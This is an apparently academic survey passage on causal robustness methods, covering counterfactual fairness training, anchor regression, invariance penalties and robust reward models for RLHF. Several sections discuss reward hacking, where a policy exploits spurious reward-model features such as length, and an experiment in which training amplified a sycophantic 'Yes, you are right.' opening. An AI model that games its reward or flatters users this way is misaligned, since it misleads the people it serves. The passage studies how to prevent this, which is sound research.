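Ehyaei and colleagues compared CAPIFY with ordinary training and with direct min–max training, which minimises the worst-case objective itself. They used two real datasets, Adult, which contains census records labelled by income, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Sex was the protected attribute in both, and their SCMs followed causal graphs from earlier work. They generated four other datasets from known equations: a linear SCM, a non-linear SCM, one with independent features, and a simulation of loan applications. They trained logistic regressions on the linear and independent data and small neural networks on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

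The table gives the main measure, the share of inputs with inconsistent decisions, with accuracy in brackets. An input has inconsistent decisions if at least one variant within $\Delta = 0.05$ gets a different decision from the original.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Direct min–max training | CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.21 (0.80) | 0.23 (0.80) | 0.07 (0.78) |
| COMPAS | 0.21 (0.68) | 0.14 (0.67) | 0.06 (0.63) |
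| Independent features | 0.05 (0.72) | 0.35 (0.59) | 0.04 (0.72) |
| Linear SCM | 0.44 (0.68) | 0.90 (0.59) | 0.19 (0.62) |
| Loan simulation | 0.35 (0.85) | 0.26 (0.67) | 0.22 (0.70) |
| Non-linear SCM | 0.57 (0.71) | 0.48 (0.34) | 0.38 (0.45) |

CAPIFY has the lowest share on every dataset. The improvement on Adult is large for a loss of two points of accuracy, and it comes almost entirely from the twins. The share of people whose twin gets a different decision fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while the share whose decision changes under small noise alone rose from 0.04 to 0.05. A method with similar gradient and curvature penalties but no twins scored 0.23 on Adult and 0.35 on COMPAS, no better than ordinary training. The worst-twin term therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, so setting $\Delta = 0$ may preserve most of it.

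A weakness of this measure is that a model that makes the same decision for everyone is perfectly consistent. On the non-linear data, CAPIFY is right only 45% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. On Adult, the model still used its input. The Matthews correlation, which is zero for a model that ignores its input, fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. On COMPAS it fell further, from 0.35 to 0.25.

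The poor results of direct min–max training are harder to explain. Minimising its objective should make twins agree, yet on the linear data it doubled the share of inconsistent decisions. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to problems reported in earlier work on adversarial training, and add that the min–max objective can produce non-linear decision boundaries, especially with many features. Non-linear boundaries may partly explain the results for the neural networks, but the two datasets with the worst deterioration used logistic regression, which has a linear boundary however it is trained.

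The objective can't have caused those two results. For any linear model that has the attribute, coded 0 or 1, among its inputs, let $c$ be the attribute's total effect on the score. The worst twin is the one with the lower score if the label is positive, and the one with the higher score if it is negative. If we change the model's weight on the attribute so that its total effect is zero, and add $c/2$ to the intercept, both twins get the score halfway between their old scores. When $c \ne 0$, this raises the worst score of every positive example by $|c|/2$ and lowers the worst score of every negative example by the same amount, so the worst-case loss falls on every example. A model with $c \ne 0$ therefore can't minimise the objective on any dataset.

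If direct training had reached the minimum, no twins would have received different decisions on either dataset, but the reported shares are 0.90 on the linear data and 0.34 on the independent data. Something must have gone wrong in the optimisation or the code. One possible reason is that Ehyaei and colleagues trained all the methods for only 10 epochs (passes through the data), partly to save time. The experiments show that CAPIFY was easier to train under these settings, but they don't show that its objective is better. Ehyaei and colleagues also acknowledge that CAPIFY's penalty for unfairness doesn't guarantee that the trained classifier is fair.

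### A shared budget: Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation

Another way to avoid the search is to change the limit on the adversary. The worst-case objective lets every input change by up to $\Delta$, whereas Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation limits the average change across the dataset. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. Ehyaei and colleagues use this method with the causal distance, which is zero between a person and their twin, and keep the labels fixed.

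The adversary can now choose any distribution within $\Delta$ of the data, which looks like a much larger problem. A duality theorem reduces it to a search over one number. Write $\ell_i(s,\delta)$ for the loss on example $i$ when its attribute is $s$ and its noise terms have changed by $\delta$. In its simplest form the theorem is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P_n)\le\Delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\Delta + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_s\, \sup_\delta\big[\ell_i(s,\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|\big]\Big\}$$

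where $P_n$ is the distribution of the training data and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance.

The number $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. It replaces the budget shared among examples, so the adversary can treat each example separately. For each one, it picks a twin, which incurs no penalty, and then moves the noise terms as long as the extra loss outweighs the extra penalty. The infimum selects the $\lambda$ at which the adversary uses exactly its budget. Many earlier duality theorems assumed that only identical points are at distance zero, which is false for twins, so Ehyaei and colleagues had to prove a new version.

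### The closed form for linear models

For a linear classifier and a linear SCM, the right penalty weight is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the vector of total effects of the unprotected noise terms on the score. In the bank example, $a = (1.5,\, 0.5)$.

1. Changing the noise terms by $\delta$ changes the score by $a^\top\delta$, which is at most $\|a\|_*\|\delta\|$.
2. Suppose the loss never changes by more than $L$ per unit of score. The extra loss is then at most $L\|a\|_*\|\delta\|$. For the logistic loss, $L = 1$.
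3. If $\lambda \ge L\|a\|_*$, moving costs at least as much as it gains. The adversary only picks the worst twin and leaves the noise terms alone.
4. If $\lambda < L\|a\|_*$, moving far enough in the worst direction is always profitable, because the logistic loss rises at nearly its full slope once the score is badly wrong. The profit has no limit, so the expression in braces is infinite.
5. The best price is therefore the lowest one that keeps the expression finite, $\lambda = L\|a\|_*$.

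Substituting this price gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P_n)\le\Delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_s \ell_i(s,0) \;+\; \Delta\, L\,\|a\|_*$$

This formula is the average loss on the worst twins plus a penalty on the weights, so the inner search only has to cover the list of twins. Ehyaei and colleagues prove it for any loss that has a maximum slope and approaches that slope far from zero, including the logistic loss and several common regression losses.

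For the bank's customer alone, the formula gives $1.313 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 1.463$, slightly more than the 1.425 found earlier. The difference arises because the adversary has a shared budget and can leave nearly all the probability where it is while moving a tiny share of it an enormous distance, to a region where the loss is steepest. The formula therefore depends on hypothetical applicants with implausibly little talent. A version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the largest movement instead of the average one restores the original objective, with a separate limit for each input.

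For squared error the corresponding result is

$$\Big(\sqrt{R_{\text{twin}}} + \Delta\|a\|_*\Big)^2$$

where $R_{\text{twin}}$ is the average squared error on the worst twins. Unlike the penalty that Moayeri and colleagues derived for an ordinary ball, this one leaves out the spurious attribute, whose total effect counts only through the twins, so a model gains nothing by shifting weight to it.

An unlimited range for the attribute forces its total effect to zero, so the first term becomes the ordinary average loss. A classifier can meet this condition and still use features that the attribute affects. For example, the bank could remove gender's total effect by subtracting 2 from every man's score, since $0.5E + 0.5I - 2G = 1.5\,U_E + 0.5\,U_I$. The adjusted score treats twins identically because it subtracts gender's contribution, but it still uses education and income, both of which gender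 affects. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore go too far in the CAPIFY paper when they infer from this condition that the classifier uses only features that the attribute doesn't affect.

Neural networks and non-linear SCMs have no closed form, but there is an approximation for small $\Delta$. With a separate limit for each input, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_s \ell_i(s,0) \;+\; \Delta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_s \big\|\nabla_\delta\, \ell_i(s,0)\big\|_* \;+\; O(\Delta^2)$$

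This is similar to CAPIFY but simpler. It drops the separate loss on the original input, takes the gradient at every twin, and weights it by $\Delta$. The proof requires the loss and the structural equations to be twice differentiable, which formally excludes ReLU networks because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero. All of these formulas also assume the SCM is known, although Ehyaei and colleagues bound the error from estimating it.

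Their experiments used logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and the linear synthetic data, again with 100 seeds. On COMPAS, the share of inconsistent decisions at $\Delta = 0.05$ fell from 0.26 with ordinary training to 0.05, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.66. On the linear data, the share fell from 0.40 to 0.04 and accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66. Both are large improvements for a small loss of accuracy. On Adult, the share fell only from 0.05 to 0.04 while accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73, which is too much accuracy to lose for such a small improvement.

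In the CAPIFY experiments, ordinary adversarial training, which ignores causes, left 90% of decisions inconsistent on the linear data. In the later experiments, it left 20%, although the data came from the same equations and the kind of model and number of epochs were the same. This gap also supports the suspicion that the earlier min–max runs failed for technical reasons. On Adult, plain logistic regression left 5% of decisions inconsistent at an accuracy of 0.79. If the two measurements are comparable, this simple model, without any special training, did slightly better than a neural network with CAPIFY.

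### Why text is different

Of these methods, only listing carries over directly to text. Gradient ascent needs to change the input by small amounts, but text can only change in discrete steps. Gradient ascent also needs structural equations to differentiate through, and text has none. A language model can write a shorter version of an answer, but it chooses one word at a time, and these discrete choices block the gradient. The closed form has the same requirements and also needs linearity.

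Images are continuous, but they too lack structural equations. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) builds a causal graph for images from general knowledge, because learning one from high-dimensional data is difficult. Its inner search still perturbs pixels in the ordinary way.

An early attempt in language moved the search from words to the numbers inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation*, worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that convert a text into lists of numbers, layer by layer. For each training text they picked another at random and mixed the two at one of the layers:

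$$\tilde h = \lambda h' + (1-\lambda)h$$

Here $h$ represents the original text, $h'$ represents the other text, and $\lambda$ is a mixing weight. Because $\lambda$ is continuous, gradient ascent works again. The search looks for a small $\lambda$ at which the model has a high loss on the original label and is confident in its answer. For classification, the search takes three steps.

This is an inner maximisation over a single number, but its purpose is almost the reverse of worst-case training over variants. Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change that leads to a different label, while worst-case training looks for the worst change that leaves the label correct. They therefore multiply the loss on the original text by the model's confidence on that text divided by its confidence on the mixture, rather than training on the mixture with the original label. No SCM determines what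 the mixture changes. The second text is random, so the mixture can differ from the first in topic, facts and tone at once, and it may not correspond to any text a person could write.

The method improved accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 50 training examples per class, the smaller BERT model's accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.3%, and with 1,000 it rose from 77.2% to 78.2%. The search contributed only part of the gain, since random mixing weights already reached 59.4% with 50 examples per class. In a question-answering task with a twentieth of the usual data, random weights gave 63.9% exact answers, compared with 62.7% for optimised weights and 51.8% for ordinary training.

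Wang and colleagues also ran a small test with a deliberate spurious feature. They collected 100 training pairs containing the phrase "on a bench", 80% of which were contradictions, and a test set of 100 pairs, 20% of which were contradictions. Test accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.48. This is encouraging, but the other two labels each made up 40% of the test set, so always predicting one of them would have scored 0.40. The result is also quite uncertain with only 100 test pairs.

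For a reward model, the developer's remaining option is to write several variants of each answer in advance and compute the loss on each. The highest loss is the exact maximum over the list, but only a lower bound on the maximum over all the variants that someone could have written. A developer who lists three ways to shorten an answer learns nothing about a fourth unless a separate search for bad variants finds it.

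## What counterfactual invariance guarantees, and penalties that aim at it

If worst-case training over a list of twins succeeds, the result is easy to describe. The earlier argument for linear models, which gave both twins the score halfway between their old ones, extends to any model $f$. Let $\bar f$ give all $k$ twins the average of $f$'s outputs on them. If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and the logistic loss are, then

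$$\ell\big(\bar f(v), y\big) \;\le\; \frac1k\sum_s \ell\big(f(\ddot v_s), y\big) \;\le\; \max_s \ell\big(f(\ddot v_s), y\big)$$

Averaging therefore never increases the worst-case loss. For $\bar f$, the worst twin has the same loss as the original input, so the worst-case objective equals the average loss. If the model class is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of the worst-case objective is the lowest average loss a model can reach while giving twins the same prediction.

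Veitch and colleagues define this counterfactual invariance formally. If $X(z)$ is the counterfactual input with the spurious feature $Z$ set to $z$, an invariant model satisfies, with probability one,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

This is the same as using only $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. Veitch and colleagues show that how the labels arose determines both when such a model keeps performing well as the data change and how to train one without counterfactual twins.

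### Whether the text causes the label

Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. In a film review, the label (the star rating) causes the text, because the reviewer already has an opinion and writes to explain it. Genre is the spurious feature here, and a flawed model changes its predicted rating when "Hugh Grant" (a romance actor) replaces "Adam Sandler" (a comedy actor). Ordinary preference data resemble the helpfulness votes, since the judge reads both answers before choosing.

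A spurious feature can predict the label without causing it for two reasons. One is a confounder, or common cause. For example, books may attract more positive reviews and also have readers who click "helpful" more often, so positive reviews tend to be rated more helpful. The other reason is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies but only excellent horror films get that many, then genre predicts the rating within the dataset.

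Veitch and colleagues derive a condition on the observed data that every counterfactually invariant model satisfies:

| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant model |
|---|---|
| The text causes the label, with a common cause but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label, with selection but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
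| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The marginal condition, $f(X) \perp Z$, means that outputs have the same distribution at every value of the spurious feature. The conditional condition requires this only among examples with the same label. In the film example, the reviewer's opinion shapes the part of the text that genre does not affect. That part therefore correlates with genre, but only through the rating, so the correlation disappears among films with the same rating.

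Enforcing the wrong condition can rule out a perfect model. Suppose the label is positive for 30% of examples with $Z=1$ and 70% of those with $Z=0$. A model that always predicts the correct label predicts positive at these same rates, so it violates the marginal condition. It satisfies the conditional one because its output is the same for all examples with the same label.

### Which changes in the data an invariant model withstands

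The guarantee covers new populations in which the causal relationships and the overall label frequencies stay the same. Only the distribution of the common cause or the rule for selecting examples may change, for example if books are rare in the training data but common after deployment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model on the training data is then also the best invariant model in the new population, provided that one of three conditions holds:

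- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from selection alone.
- The text causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and it comes from a common cause alone, whose effect on the label simply adds to that of $X_Z^{\perp}$.

When the label causes the text, the proof is mostly Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y \mid X_Z^{\perp}) \;\propto\; P(X_Z^{\perp} \mid Y)\, P(Y)$$

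Neither factor on the right changes between the populations, so the best prediction from $X_Z^{\perp}$ doesn't change either.

This compares invariant models only with each other. Two more conditions must hold for the best invariant model to have the lowest worst-case risk of all models. The association must be purely spurious, so that the parts of the input that $Z$ affects add no information about the label, and every value of $Z$ must occur with at least two different labels. A small example shows why invariance is then the safest choice. Suppose half the labels are positive and the only available feature is a spurious one that agrees with the label 80% of the time. A model that assigns 80% probability to the label the feature indicates has an average logarithmic loss of 0.500, while one that ignores the feature has a loss of 0.693. If agreement falls to 20% in a new population, the first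 model's loss rises to 1.332, while the second's stays at 0.693.

Without these conditions, invariance can make a model discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues give a counterexample in which the input is 1 exactly when both $Y$ and $Z$ are 1. For example, suppose a response contains a successful check of its result exactly when it is both correct and long. A shortened version would lack the check, so an invariant model can't use it. But a response with such a check is correct in every population, so a model that gives it credit does better everywhere.

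### Interventions of limited strength

Protection against arbitrarily large changes also costs accuracy when the changes are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, worked out a compromise for linear models. An anchor is an observed variable that influences the data from outside, such as the laboratory or the period in which someone collected them. Their example has the equations

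$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

where the anchor $A$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $H$ is hidden, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. To make this concrete, let $X$ be the amount of detail in an answer, $A$ a guideline that asks writers for more or less of it, $H$ the writer's expertise and $Y$ the reader's rating. Detail raises the rating directly, by 1 per unit, and is also a sign of expertise.

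Now suppose that a new guideline shifts the amount of detail by $t$. If we predict the rating as $bX$, the expected squared error is

$$(b-1)^2 t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (b-1)^2 + 1$$

With the causal coefficient, $b = 1$, the error is 5 for any $t$. Ordinary least squares chooses $b = 5/3$, which is better for small shifts but much worse for large ones. Anchor regression instead minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-bX)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-bX)\big)^2\big]$$

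where $P_A$ extracts the part of the prediction error that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and $\mathrm{Id}-P_A$ leaves the rest. In this example the solution is $b = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and as $\gamma$ grows, $b$ approaches the causal coefficient.

| Method | $b$ | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1.8$ | Error at $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
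| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised loss equals the highest expected squared error over all shifts up to a strength that $\gamma$ determines. Here the limit is $|t| \le \sqrt{\gamma}$, or about 2.24 for $\gamma = 5$. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ continues to beat the causal coefficient past this limit, until $|t|$ reaches about 3.46. The causal coefficient protects only against shifts in $X$. In a similar example where the hidden variable shifts instead, it did worse than both alternatives at every strength.

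Anchor regression stabilises a model's errors, not its outputs, so it is only a loose counterpart to counterfactual invariance. In worst-case training, the closest equivalent to a moderate $\gamma$ is a limited range of variants. For example, a developer who expects answers of 50 to 500 words has little reason to train on variants of 5,000 words.

The theorem assumes linear structural equations and an observed anchor. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, need neither. They use data from two environments and assume little more than finite variances. Their worst-case risk is

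$$\tfrac12 R_+(\beta) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} R_\Delta^+(\beta)$$

where $R_+$ is the sum of the model's risks in the two environments and $R_\Delta^+$ is a penalty based on how the environments differ. The model still has to be linear in its weights, with squared error as the loss, so the result doesn't cover a neural reward model.

### Matching the distributions of scores

The independence conditions suggest a way to train without twins: penalise a model for violating them. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference in the averages of any function from a chosen family. For a spurious feature and a label with values 0 and 1, the two penalties are

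$$\text{marginal: } \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f \mid Z{=}0),\, P(f \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\, P(f \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

Training adds one of these penalties, weighted by $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss. This requires a measurement of $Z$ for every example but no counterfactual variants.

In one test, Veitch and colleagues attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in product reviews, so that the suffix correlated with the rating. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterfactual of each review. The conditional penalty is the right one here because the rating causes the text. With that penalty, the swap changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. In a second test with real reviews, where the label again caused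 the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty.

Satisfying the condition doesn't make a model invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a model's output would change under an intervention. Suppose that half of all answers are mathematical solutions and half are poems, and that half of each are long. A reward model scores long solutions and short poems $1$, and short solutions and long poems $-1$. Long and short answers then have identical score distributions, so the marginal penalty is zero, yet changing the length of any answer changes its score by 2. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would make solutions longer and poems shorter. Worst-case training would find the problem immediately, given a long and a short variant of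 each answer.

Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with only discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant model has to ignore every variable that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects every variable, the model's output must be constant. The bank in the earlier example could subtract gender's effect from income because income was continuous and the effect was additive, but such corrections almost never work exactly with discrete variables.

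The conditional condition is still valuable when the aim is stable average performance. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which accompanies a software library, gives a short derivation. If $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, then

$$P(f(X)=\hat y) = \sum_y P(f(X)=\hat y \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y)$$

and the link between $Z$ and $Y$ no longer appears. A stronger or weaker link in new data therefore leaves the average loss unchanged, even if the model isn't invariant for individual inputs. This is reassuring for a classifier that receives inputs passively, but less so for a reward model, because the language model in training can seek out the inputs on which the reward model fails.

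Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the penalty to reward models. They sort answers into $M$ bins by the spurious feature, such as length, and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'\in[M]} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. This is the marginal version. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

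Their clearest result concerns sycophancy. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each reward model and drew 50 answers per test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. The theory of Veitch and colleagues may explain the gap. The experimenters placed the phrase according to the label, so the label caused that part of the text, and under the theory this case calls for the conditional penalty.

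The other results are more mixed. On film reviews where positive sentiment was correlated with a particular topic, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most, but its average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic was only about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the marginal penalty. On a test of demographic discrimination with real preference data, the marginal penalty did best, reducing the overall score from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty reduced it to 0.084. That also fits the theory, since real judges read the text before choosing. Wang and colleagues also report that their method gives a better trade-off between win rate and length than a simple length penalty does.

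For length, though, even the marginal condition is doubtful. It assumes that the parts of the input that length doesn't affect are independent of length. But hard questions get longer answers, and careful writers may be both more accurate and more thorough. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their penalty discards more information than necessary. An accurate reward model would then have different score distributions for short and long answers, and the penalty would penalize that difference.

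Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, raise a similar objection, that matching distributions can make the scores of genuinely different answers collapse together. They describe the penalty as matching preferred answers to rejected ones, which isn't what Wang and colleagues do, but the concern applies to length bins too. Their own method penalises the information that the model's internal representation $H$ of a pair contains about a named attribute $b$, such as which answer is longer. A small network $q$ learns to predict $b$ from $H$, and the reward model minimises

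$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b' \mid H)\big]$$

alongside the preference loss, where $b'$ is the attribute of a randomly chosen pair. The difference is large when $q$ can tell the right attribute from a random one. Comparing the two answers within a pair avoids forcing all long answers to score like all short ones. But if better answers really are longer, the representation still has to lose some information about quality.

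### Splitting the representation

All these penalties require a named spurious feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's internal representation $h$ of an answer into $z^c$, for causal attributes, and $z^{nc}$, for everything else.

1. A reward head, which is a single linear layer, computes the score from $z^c$ alone.
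2. An adversarial head, also linear, tries to predict the human preference from $z^{nc}$.
3. The gradient from the adversarial head changes sign before it reaches the rest of the network. The head learns to predict preferences, while the network learns to make $z^{nc}$ useless for that purpose.
4. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts together, so that the network can't simply throw information away.

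The full objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\alpha,\psi,\eta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^c_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^c_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\omega$ are the parameters of the adversarial head, and the other symbols under the minimum are the parameters of the rest of the network. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the pairwise preference loss on the scores, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss for the adversarial head, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold.

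Like worst-case training, this has a minimum and a maximum, but its adversary is a second predictor that reads part of the representation. This adversarial head leaves the input unchanged rather than searching over variants of it. Defeating the head shows only that a linear layer can't recover preferences from $z^{nc}$. The score could still change when an answer gets longer.

The objective also does not distinguish a causal attribute from an equally predictive spurious feature, such as length. Because length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversarial head could use it if $z^{nc}$ contained it, so training would push length out of $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term favours keeping it somewhere, and the only other place is $z^c$, which determines the score. The limit on $z^c$ discourages excess information, but the preference loss favours keeping length there because it helps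 predict the label.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is recoverable up to an invertible transformation. But the theorem assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious factors vary enough, and that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in every environment. The training objective doesn't use environments, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method as trained should work.

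It still worked well in the experiments. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the better answer higher. The distribution-matching model was given the spurious feature in advance, unlike CausalRM. In the dialogue tests, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then to a random 30% of the test answers.

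| Test | Ordinary reward model | Distribution matching | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other benchmarks | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, other benchmarks | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |

Models trained by reinforcement learning with CausalRM also did better at math. Their final answers were correct 89.6% of the time on the other benchmarks, compared with 83.1% for models trained with the ordinary reward model.

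By the argument above, the planted phrase should end up in $z^c$, yet CausalRM lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on dialogue from the same source, while the ordinary model lost 11.4. The adversarial head seems to account for only part of this difference. Removing it lowered accuracy with the planted phrase from 70.6% to 67.3%, while removing the two KL terms lowered it to 46.0%. The KL terms limit the information in the representation, which may matter most, perhaps because it makes a simple shortcut harder to combine with everything else, but the experiments don't show why it helps.

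Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematical answers by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for distribution matching. Similar averages are encouraging, but the reward model that favours long solutions and short poems would have them too. In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct final result in individual answers with a wrong one and left the rest alone. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, against 65.0% for the ordinary model, which shows greater sensitivity to a causal attribute. The equivalent test for a spurious feature would change the length of individual answers without changing their content.

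*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first learns a representation meant to be free of bias, then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to it.

### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | What the developer must supply | What success in training shows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training on twins | A way to produce twins that still deserve the label | Low loss on every listed twin of the training examples |
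| Anchor regression | An observed anchor, a linear model and a limit on future shifts | Low worst-case error for shifts within the limit |
| Distribution matching (Wang and colleagues) | The spurious feature, measured for every answer, and the reason it correlates with the label | Similar score distributions at all values of the feature |
| Information penalty (Li and colleagues) | The spurious feature, measured for every pair | A trained network can't recover the feature from the representation |
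| CausalRM | No named feature, but an assumption that causal and spurious parts are separable | A linear layer can't recover preferences from the discarded part |

Distribution matching requires much less causal knowledge than constructing twins does. It needs no structural equations, only whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and where the correlation comes from, although a mistake about either can make the model worse. CausalRM is useful when nobody knows which features are spurious, but it doesn't let the developer directly specify what the score should ignore. Only worst-case training checks individual answers, which matters most when a language model will learn to exploit the reward model.

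Wang and colleagues chose a penalty because they considered it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50. A language model can at least attempt the rewrite, so it is possible to train directly on generated pairs.

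## Generating counterfactual variants for reward models

The easiest way to make such pairs is to reuse existing answers without rewriting them. *RRM* (short for robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes answers from a preference dataset and puts them under different prompts.

### Answers under other people's prompts

In their causal graph, a judge's choice depends on how well each answer serves the prompt. It may also depend on "artifacts" such as length, bold type and stock opening phrases, which are determined by the two answers alone. Changing the prompt while keeping the answers separates the two influences, because it changes how well each answer serves the prompt without changing the artifacts.

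For each prompt, Liu and colleagues borrow the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts picked at random. Together with the prompt's own two answers, this gives six answers and fifteen possible pairs:

1. The prompt's own two answers keep their original label.
2. In eight pairs, one answer is the prompt's own and the other is borrowed. The prompt's own answer wins, even if it was the rejected one, because it at least addresses the question.
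3. In the remaining six pairs, both answers are borrowed. They get a tie label, meaning that they deserve the same score.

In the eight mixed pairs, winners and losers come from the same pool of answers, so on average the longer one wins half the time. In their original data, the longer answer won about 60% of comparisons. For the crude reward model that uses only length, the best bonus would be $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Over all fifteen pairs, counting a tie as half a win, the longer answer wins a share of

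$$\frac{0.6 + 8 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0.5}{15} = 0.507$$

and the best bonus falls to 0.03. The new pairs dilute the bias without removing it, since the original pairs are still in the data. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no causal arrow from artifacts to the label, which seems too strong for this reason.

A reward model learns little from most of the mixed pairs, because one answer is obviously off topic. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept a pair only if the predicted probability missed its target by at least 0.2. The target is 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

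With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The gain was largest on Chat Hard, its set of subtle conversational questions (51.54% to 65.57%), but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues also ranked answers with each reward model and trained language models on the rankings using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to preference pairs. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.49% with RRM and 33.46% with the ordinary reward model, and answers were 29% shorter with RRM.

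The tie-labelled pairs contributed little to this result. Without them, the win rate was 51.73% and the score on a second benchmark was slightly higher. Most of the effect came from the mixed pairs. The reward model learns from them that an answer should be on topic, but learns almost nothing about which of two relevant answers is more accurate.

### Paraphrases

The simplest way to vary an answer while keeping its prompt fixed is to paraphrase it, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) do in *reWordBench*. They first measured how fragile reward models are by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench that should not change which answer is better. Some are templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos or a round trip through machine translation. One swaps two answer formats in RewardBench, where every correct mathematical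 answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. This swap cut the accuracy of one leading reward model from over 95% to 73%.

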